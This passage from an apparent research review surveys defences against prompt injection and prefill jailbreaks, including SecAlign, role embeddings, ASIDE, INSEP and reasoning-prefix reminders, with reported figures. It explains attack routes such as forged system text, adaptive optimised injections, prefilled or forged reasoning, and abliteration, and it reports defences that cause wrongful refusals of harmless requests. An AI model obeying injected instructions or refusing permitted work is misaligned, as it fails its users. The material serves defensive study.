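| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The training had little effect on the models' general helpfulness. It stopped the near-copies, which the filter lets through, but more than half of the GCG attacks still worked.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame this on training that shows the model only the right answer. Making one answer more likely does little to make a particular wrong answer less likely, because a model can write a vast number of others. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For an input x with an injected instruction, w is the answer to the developer and l is the answer to the injection. With P for the model in training and P0 for the same model before training, the method minimises:

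margin = log [P(w | x) ÷ P0(w | x)] − log [P(l | x) ÷ P0(l | x)]

loss = log(1 + exp(−0.1 × margin))

The margin starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training leaves w as likely as before but makes l less likely by a factor of e^20, the margin rises to 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training can therefore reduce the loss just by making the wrong answer less likely, and it did. The average log probability of answers to the injection fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

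After SecAlign training, the strongest attack tested succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures were 27% and 45% after StruQ training, and 89% and 97% with no defence. SecAlign trains models only on simple injections, so their resistance to optimised ones is impressive. However, most of the tests injected the same instruction, which was to print one word.

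### A role for every token

In a long document, most tokens are far from the nearest delimiter, and nothing in their own vectors shows who wrote them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give each token a second vector for its role, which can be system, user, data or output. The model's input for a token with ID t and role r is:

input vector = token embedding(t) + role embedding(r)

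This adds only four vectors to the model, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts them along with the other weights.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, need no extra vectors. They leave instruction tokens alone and rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The method divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair in the same way:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Take the sentence "Answer in French." A user might type it, or an agent might find it on a hotel's web page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedding of "French" has only two components, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose also that Wu's method has learned a role embedding of (0.1, 0.0) for users and (−0.3, 0.4) for data. The model then receives:

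| Method | "French" from the user | "French" from the hotel page |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Segment embedding | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| ASIDE | (0.6, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.6) |

With ordinary embeddings, only the surrounding tokens distinguish the two sentences, and the hotel can forge a user marker. With the other two methods, the application assigns the role based on where the text came from, so a marker forged by the hotel gets the data role too.

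The model still has to learn how to use this information. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on examples without injections. With reserved delimiters alone, the model resisted four kinds of injection 50.6% of the time on average, and adding role embeddings raised this to 66.4%. When the training data included injections, role embeddings raised resistance to attacks in unfamiliar positions from 82.9% to 90.3%.

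The role embeddings helped only when combined with reserved delimiters. In a larger set of 17 attacks, again with ordinary training data, resistance was 24.8% for the unmodified model, 24.5% with role embeddings alone, and 51.0% with both role embeddings and delimiters.

Zverev and colleagues trained six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, also without any injections. Their main test inserts an unrelated request into either the instructions or the data, and a model scores high if it follows the request only when it appears in the instructions. ASIDE raised this separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models using only delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

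They then measured the success rate of injections on standard benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in text or code that the model has to process. The StruQ tests use attacks like those above, and the second version also changes where the injection appears. These are averages over the six models:

| Test | Delimiters and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
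| StruQ attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, changed position | 45% | 36% |

The last row's improvement comes almost entirely from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the other four models, the average fell only from about 50% to 49%. The Qwen3 result is also uncertain because its starting rate varied greatly between training runs.

Segment embeddings did little in these experiments. On Llama-2-13B, the StruQ attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time without them and 44.2% with them. Wu and colleagues' figures for the same base model correspond to a larger fall, from 49.4% to 33.7%. The two groups used different versions of the training data, and the benefit may depend on such details.

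Zverev and colleagues provide better evidence that ASIDE's rotation itself causes the improvement. When they gave the injected words instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, the finished model followed almost twice as many injections.

Someone with the weights could still use a search like MetaBreak's to look for tokens whose rotated embeddings are close to those of useful instruction words. ASIDE's main experiments used fixed sets of attacks, which wouldn't reveal such a weakness.

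### Repeating the role in deeper layers

A role signal that is clear in the first layer may fade in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With segment embeddings, the probes were perfect at the start, but in later layers they were about as accurate as probes on a model without role embeddings. With ASIDE, the signal stayed stronger throughout.

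Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, address this by supplying the role again inside the network. Each layer has its own trainable embedding for each privilege level, and the model combines the embedding for a token's level with that token's hidden state. The model therefore marks a web page's tokens as low-privilege repeatedly as they pass through the network.

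Tests of this approach covered several models and training methods and used gradient-guided attacks. The attack success rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with the best earlier methods, with no significant loss of usefulness. The remaining success rate depends on the starting rate. From 80%, a 1.6-fold reduction would leave 50%, while a 9.2-fold reduction would leave less than 9%.

### What a model learns from separation training

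A model can do well on these tests without learning who wrote what. In most training sets, hostile instructions appear only in the user's message or the data, so a model could learn to ignore text that looks like an attack. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning it on examples modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

The system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for specific investment advice. The researchers then added an order to ignore this restriction, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the order came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. Refusing isn't clearly wrong when the order is in the system prompt, since the prompt then contradicts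 itself, but the training had made the model less sensitive to the order's source.

To study this without familiar attack phrases, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless but ambiguous inputs. In one example, the system prompt asks the model to classify questions, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", which the model should label rather than answer. They then tested the model on attacks meant to extract a password-checking prompt or make the model grant access.

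The model had learned to recognise types of task. For instance, it tended to obey a request to check grammar because similar tasks appeared as system instructions in its training data. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user text. They corrected this by adding swapped examples to the training data.

The improved model relied on position. It treated the text nearest the beginning as the system's instruction and gave everything after that roughly equal weight. In one test, it was 100% accurate when the key instruction came first, but less than 50% accurate when general sentences, such as a reminder that the model is an AI assistant, came before it. Inserting blank filler or changing only the position numbers had a similar effect, so the content of the sentences wasn't the main cause. This fits the role probes of Ye and colleagues, where the system score fell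 as the prompt went on.

Real system prompts often begin with general remarks, so this shortcut could easily matter in practice. Wang and colleagues could reduce it with still more examples, but they expected other shortcuts to replace it. They preferred to strengthen the difference between roles by changing the position ID, the number that gives each token's place in the sequence. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets:

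position = k + 1 + d

The gap d was 512 for Llama. The order within each role stays the same, and the model adapts to the gap during fine-tuning. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama resisted after different kinds of training. Gandalf and TensorTrust are online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Specially trained delimiters | Position gap | Swapped examples added |
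|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extracting the prompt | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, gaining access | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

Better delimiters made little difference. The swapped examples helped more than the gap on the TensorTrust tests, but they also produced the model with the position shortcut. Combining the two worked better than the examples alone.

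Wang and colleagues suggest using the same tests on segment embeddings. A role embedding gives the model a reliable signal, but if position or style predicts the right answer equally well during training, the model may still rely on those.

### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign against optimised attacks, but mostly with methods designed for other targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study that Willison summarised, tested 12 published defences, including StruQ and a successor to SecAlign, with attacks adapted to each one.

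A reinforcement learning attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. The attack trained a model to propose text to place before the data, using a score for each attempt as the reward. Many of the successful attacks imitated a system prompt in ordinary words, which a filter for reserved tokens doesn't remove.

Only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with an improved version of SecAlign's method. The success rate rose to 96% when Nasr and colleagues used a language model to repeatedly alter the most promising injections. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also presents attacks that break fine-tuned defences, and these exploit the model's architecture.

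Even fixed tests can give different results. GPT-4o mini, whose training includes the instruction hierarchy, followed only 1% of one kind of injection in the SecAlign study. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reported success rates of 68% and 75% for a combined attack on the same model in two benchmarks.

None of the 12 defences in the adaptive study marks roles in the embeddings, so the results don't directly apply to methods that do. Wu and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test of role embeddings, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote an injection to improve it. Across three training sets, role embeddings raised resistance from 39.9% to 57.2%, from 13.5% to 34.6% and from 65.4% to 69.7%, but the attacker still succeeded between 30% and 65% of the time.

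Some of the attacks found by Nasr and colleagues would be difficult to stop even if the model could distinguish roles perfectly, because they present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. For example, a hotel page could state that guests must send their booking request in French. A model that correctly treats this as data might still write in French, because it has to use facts from the page to make the booking. Marking the page as data doesn't show whether the requirement is genuine.

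*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive setups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and sent more than 20,000 attacks. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all the secrets in their prompts. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked the output, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, because code can recognise a known secret much more easily than harmful advice.

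*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models without enforced separation. It combines three arguments:

- Shared embeddings prevent the model from reliably identifying where text came from.
- Attention lets untrusted text influence the computation that controls the reply.
- Finite training can't cover every way of wording the same instruction.

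Role embeddings weaken the first argument because the application specifies where the text came from. They don't address the second, because the model still attends to the hotel page when generating its output. The paper therefore calls for separate channels in the architecture. Its claim concerns only perfect prevention, so it doesn't rule out defences that make attacks rare.

Newer proposals continue both approaches. *SecOPD* (August 2026) trains models to resist adaptive injections, and *Heads of Security* (October 2026) adds learned gates to the model's attention.

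### Open requests and local models

Role separation can stop a user from passing as the system or the model. If someone types a forged assistant turn into a chat window, a server with role embeddings can mark every token in it as user text. But when a person openly asks for help with a weapon, every token already has the correct role, so a refusal has to depend on something other than role separation.

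The researchers mostly accept this limit. StruQ treats jailbreaks as a separate problem, and SecAlign assumes that the instruction itself is harmless. Wu and colleagues did find that role embeddings improved refusals by up to 18 percentage points in some categories of harmful requests paired with jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Such prompts often tell the model to disregard its rules, so a model that better recognizes which instructions take priority could plausibly resist them. But against adaptive jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, their models responded safely to at most two. Adding role embeddings changed that number by at most one, as the researchers expected.

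It is less clear whether role embeddings would help against forged turns sent through an API, because these would normally get the same embedding as genuine replies. Wu and colleagues note that developers can add further roles, for example to distinguish tool results from web pages. A provider could add one for assistant text supplied by the caller, but the main experiments on segment embeddings and ASIDE covered only single-turn conversations.

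None of these methods constrains someone who runs the model locally, because that person chooses the token IDs and the roles. When Wu and colleagues gave injected data the user's role embedding, resistance to a simple injection fell from 82.2% to 76.4%, from 77.9% to 71.6% and from 87.0% to 76.9% with the three training sets. They made this change to study the mechanism, but anyone with the weights can do the same, or label their own text as system instructions.

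## Can a model be trained to refuse after its reply has begun?

Ideally, a model would stop and refuse at any point in a harmful reply, whoever wrote the text before that point. In the earlier notation, the chance of a refusal given x and a1 to ak would stay high for every opening and every length k. Qi and colleagues' repair came close to this for short prefills, but in a later test of the same idea, protection weakened as prefills got longer. A convincing defence also has to work on openings that weren't in the training data, without making the model refuse harmless requests.

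### Circuit breakers and training on many openings

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers in 2024. This training method pushes the hidden states that accompany harmful output towards unrelated ones, so a harmful answer should break down even if the model has already started it.

*INSEP* (November 2026) trains on refusals directly. The researchers, at JPMorgan Chase, used a pool of 86 compliant openings, including stock phrases, headings and the first lines of numbered lists. At each training step, they put a randomly chosen opening a after a harmful request x and trained the model to continue with r, its own normal refusal of that request. This part of the training minimises:

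average of [−log P(r | x, a)]

Two further terms preserve the model's ordinary refusals and its answers to harmless requests. A fourth targets abliteration, which estimates the refusal direction from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Let p be how far a request's hidden state lies along that direction. The fourth term reduces:

separability = (mean p of harmful requests − mean p of harmless requests)² ÷ (variance of p for harmful requests + variance of p for harmless requests)

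Once the two groups overlap along this direction, the attacker's estimate carries little information about refusal. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC for separating the groups along it fell from 0.997 to 0.488, no better than guessing. A different direction still separated them almost perfectly, so the model had kept its information about harm.

The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with a harmful request, so the harm figures below are average scores, not attack success rates. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's hidden states while training it to behave safely. ReFAT trains the model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed.

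| Defence | Harm under prefilling, eight models | Harm under prefilling, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherent replies, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.101 | 5.1% | 99.0% |
| INSEP | 0.036 | 0.022 | 6.4% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 5.0% | 99.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.003 | 0.002 | 8.1% | 86.5% |
| ReFAT | 0.503 | 0.528 | 3.9% | 98.7% |

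On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the harm score by about 90% with little downside, and the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test didn't change. Latent adversarial training made Llama-3.2-1B refuse 86% of harmless requests, so its seemingly better results are misleading.

The circuit breaker results are harder to judge. With the published settings, the method hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B, but a search for better settings greatly improved its overall score. On Mistral-7B, it produced very low harm scores, but only 62% of the replies were coherent.

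ReFAT made prefilling more effective, so training against abliteration doesn't necessarily help with prefilled replies. Adding INSEP's prefill term to ReFAT cut its harm score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still worse than the undefended model. When the researchers removed this term from INSEP, the score rose from 0.022 to 0.062. Removing the separability term instead lowered it to 0.010. INSEP's resistance to prefilling therefore seems to come from ordinary training on refusals, with and without prefilled openings, rather than from the separability term, which targets abliteration.

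The test openings weren't among the 86 used in training, but the researchers fixed them in advance. One form was a phrase of acceptance followed by a colon and a line break, and the other turned the request into a title. The earlier tests of prefilling showed that generic agreement is one of the weaker kinds of prefill and that small changes of wording can matter a lot. An attacker who tries several styles might therefore do much better against INSEP than these scores suggest.

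INSEP's openings are also short, while Qi and colleagues trained on up to 100 tokens of an actual harmful answer. The results give little evidence that an INSEP model would stop several paragraphs into such an answer.

### Making the decision first

If the first tokens largely settle what follows, a developer can use them for an explicit safety decision. In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), the model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its reply. Reinforcement learning trains the decision with a simple rule:

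reward = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise

The researchers built every training conversation from a request they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so a program could check the model's decision without a judge. The rule requires a reply because the model could otherwise earn the reward by writing only REFUSE.

The table compares each original model with the version trained on this rule. XSTest and XSB measure wrongful refusals, and general ability is the average score on six standard benchmarks.

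| Model | Safe replies under attack | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 64.6 |

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. That understates it, since both trained models wrongly refused more than half of the XSB requests. Part of the safety gain also came from the system prompt that asks for this format. The prompt raised Qwen3-8B to 71.8% before any training.

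These attacks spread a harmful request over several messages and didn't prefill the reply. When the researchers forced the model to write REFUSE, the reply that followed was safe every time, even before training. The decision therefore strongly controls the reply, which is a weakness if an attacker can write the decision. A caller who can prefill could supply a favourable assessment and the word COMPLY, and the model would then probably comply.

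### Stepping in partway through

A host can also interrupt a reply that is already under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) does this by inserting the assistant header a second time, after whatever text a the reply already contains:

b + user + m + e + b + assistant + a + b + assistant

The model's hidden states at the inserted header differ clearly between harmful and harmless replies, so a program that reads them could stop the harmful ones. This fits the hypothesis that models base safety decisions on the template region. It may also help explain why typed openings failed on hosted chatbots, where the platform's own header gave the model another chance to refuse.

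*Any-Depth Alignment* tests models with harmful prefills of tens to thousands of tokens. Any claim that a model can recover at every depth needs tests this long, because a model trained to refuse within the first 100 tokens may not have learned to refuse later in its reply.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise the whole reply at once. Their method, SEA, begins with a draft and represents each position as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, not as a fixed token. A separate reward model rates the draft y, and gradients show how changing each position would affect this score:

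score = log P(y | x) + α × reward(x, y)

The first term keeps the reply plausible for the original model, the second favours replies that people would prefer, and α sets the balance. SEA adjusts all the positions in small steps and then converts the result into text.

On one harmful request, the divergence between the draft and the revised reply was about 5 at most positions and nearly 8 towards the end. By contrast, safety training usually causes most of the change in the first few tokens.

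Yuan and colleagues tested prefilling with 50 AdvBench requests, three short prefill lengths and two 1-billion-parameter models. The instruction-tuned model gave no harmful answers at any of these lengths. With seven prefilled tokens, the attack success rate on the other model was 86% lower than when a reward model picked the best of 32 replies. Picking the best reply helps less because all 32 continue from the same harmful opening.

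The test is too small and its prefills too short to establish that SEA works at every depth. SEA didn't reduce the instruction-tuned model's mathematical ability, and the model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. But the main experiments don't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. SEA is also slow and memory-intensive. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about 9 seconds per reply and 48 gigabytes of memory on each of two data-centre chips.

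### Writing the start of the reasoning

Developers can also use prefilling, by starting the model's reasoning with a safety check. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) uses the same technique as typed-delimiter attacks, but for defense. It adds the marker that opens a reasoning block to the user's input, followed by a statement that the model will first check whether the request is safe and refuse if it isn't.

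The added text cut the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by repeated mutation, from 40.2% to zero on Qwen3-8B and from 70.8% to zero on DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model. On the small Qwen3-0.6B, it cut the success rate of Virtual Context, the tested attack closest to prefilling, from 82.7% to 8.3%.

On AdvBench, the safety check barely changed AutoDAN's success rate against that small model, from 97.1% to 97.0%, although a plain instruction to answer safely reduced it to 58.0%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the check reduced it to 33.3%. The undefended AutoDAN rates for the four Qwen3 models are nearly identical on both benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, so it's unclear how much the check helps the smallest model. Yang didn't measure wrongful refusals or loss of ability.

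Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, measured both. Their method, SafeRemind, waits until the model seems to have settled on a course. At the end of each line of reasoning, it calculates the entropy of the next token:

entropy = −Σ_v P(v) × log P(v)

SafeRemind inserts a reminder to consider safety when the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities falls below 0.5. By default, it does this once per reply. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.20 when one of the two has a probability of 95%. The table compares this method with reminders at fixed places, using the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to harmful requests.

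| Where the reminder goes | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| In the reasoning, fixed | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer, fixed | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, after an entropy drop | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Waiting for an entropy drop preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but refusals of harmless requests still more than quadrupled. With SafeRemind, the model tends to avoid questions such as what kind of drug crack is. Allowing up to four reminders raised the share of safe replies to 97.0%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests to 24.4%.

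### Does the model actually think it over?

Kim and colleagues believe the reminder makes the model reconsider. The reminder could also work like any other prefill, by giving the model cautious text to continue. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning models deliberate about safety at all.

They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. On four open-weight models, it predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They then cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight final answers from each. With q for the share of refusals, they measured how undecided the outcome still was:

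variance = 4 × q × (1 − q)

The variance is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0.19 when one of them happens 95% of the time. The average variance across requests was below 0.2 for every model after only a fifth of the reasoning. An early decision isn't necessarily bad, since many requests are easy to judge, but it means the later reasoning has little effect on the outcome.

Ri and colleagues also retested SafeRemind and two similar methods on harmful requests harder than those in the usual benchmarks. SafePath puts a short safety text at the start of the reasoning.

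| Model | Harmful answered, no defence | Harmful answered, SafePath | Harmful answered, SafeRemind | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, SafePath | Harmless refused, SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 49.1% | 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
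| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |

Both methods made every model refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. Their results were similar on three of the four models, so the timing of the reminder mattered less here than in the original study. Six training methods for safer reasoning did no better on this measure. ThinkSafe, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers to 30.9% but raised its wrongful refusals to 44.6%. None of the nine defences reduced both harmful answers and wrongful refusals on any of the four models.

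Reminders usually made models' reasoning switch less often between refusing and complying. On Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind reduced these switches by 78%. If reminders worked by making models deliberate, the switches should have become more frequent. The result therefore supports the view that a defensive prefix works much as the attack does, because the model continues from the text it is given. Such a prefix can still be worthwhile for a service that can tolerate unnecessary refusals.

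A defensive prefix is also useful only if the attacker can't replace it. Callers who can write the reasoning block, as DeepSeek's API allows, could fill it with a forged safety analysis, an attack that worked well against gpt-oss-120b. To prevent this, the host has to add the prefix after any text from the caller.

### Which defences survive a download?

A company that hosts a model can combine these methods with controls outside the model. The simplest is to reject prefilled replies, as Anthropic now does. Hosts can also limit the number of requests, withdraw a customer's access, or add a monitor that reads only the prompt. Someone who downloads the weights chooses which software runs with them, and so can leave out most of these defences.

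| Defence | On a hosted model | On downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting prefilled replies | Removes the caller's control of the opening | The user runs software that accepts prefills |
| Filters on requests and replies | Can catch harmful text whatever its origin | The user leaves them out |
| Safety text in the reasoning | Helps if the caller can't overwrite it | The user leaves it out |
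| SEA or an inserted assistant header | The host applies it during generation | The user leaves it out |
| Training to refuse after an opening | Makes prefilling less effective | Remains until the user changes the weights |

Only the defense in the last row offers any protection when someone else controls the computer running the model, and that protection depends on what the person is willing to do. INSEP holds up fairly well against people who prefill or use standard abliteration tools. Heretic, a program that searches for the best way to abliterate a model, achieved an average harm score of 0.081 on INSEP models and 0.820 on undefended ones across the eight models.

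An attacker who adapts to INSEP can do more damage. INSEP normally protects the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. When the researchers let the attack choose among the last five tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm score was 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced the score to 0.133, but required more than three times as many training steps. The researchers didn't test an attacker who searches for a new refusal direction on the defended model.

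Fine-tuning removes the protection more directly. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. None of the other six defences did meaningfully better, and four scored slightly worse than the undefended model. The researchers left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it hardly distinguished between the defences.
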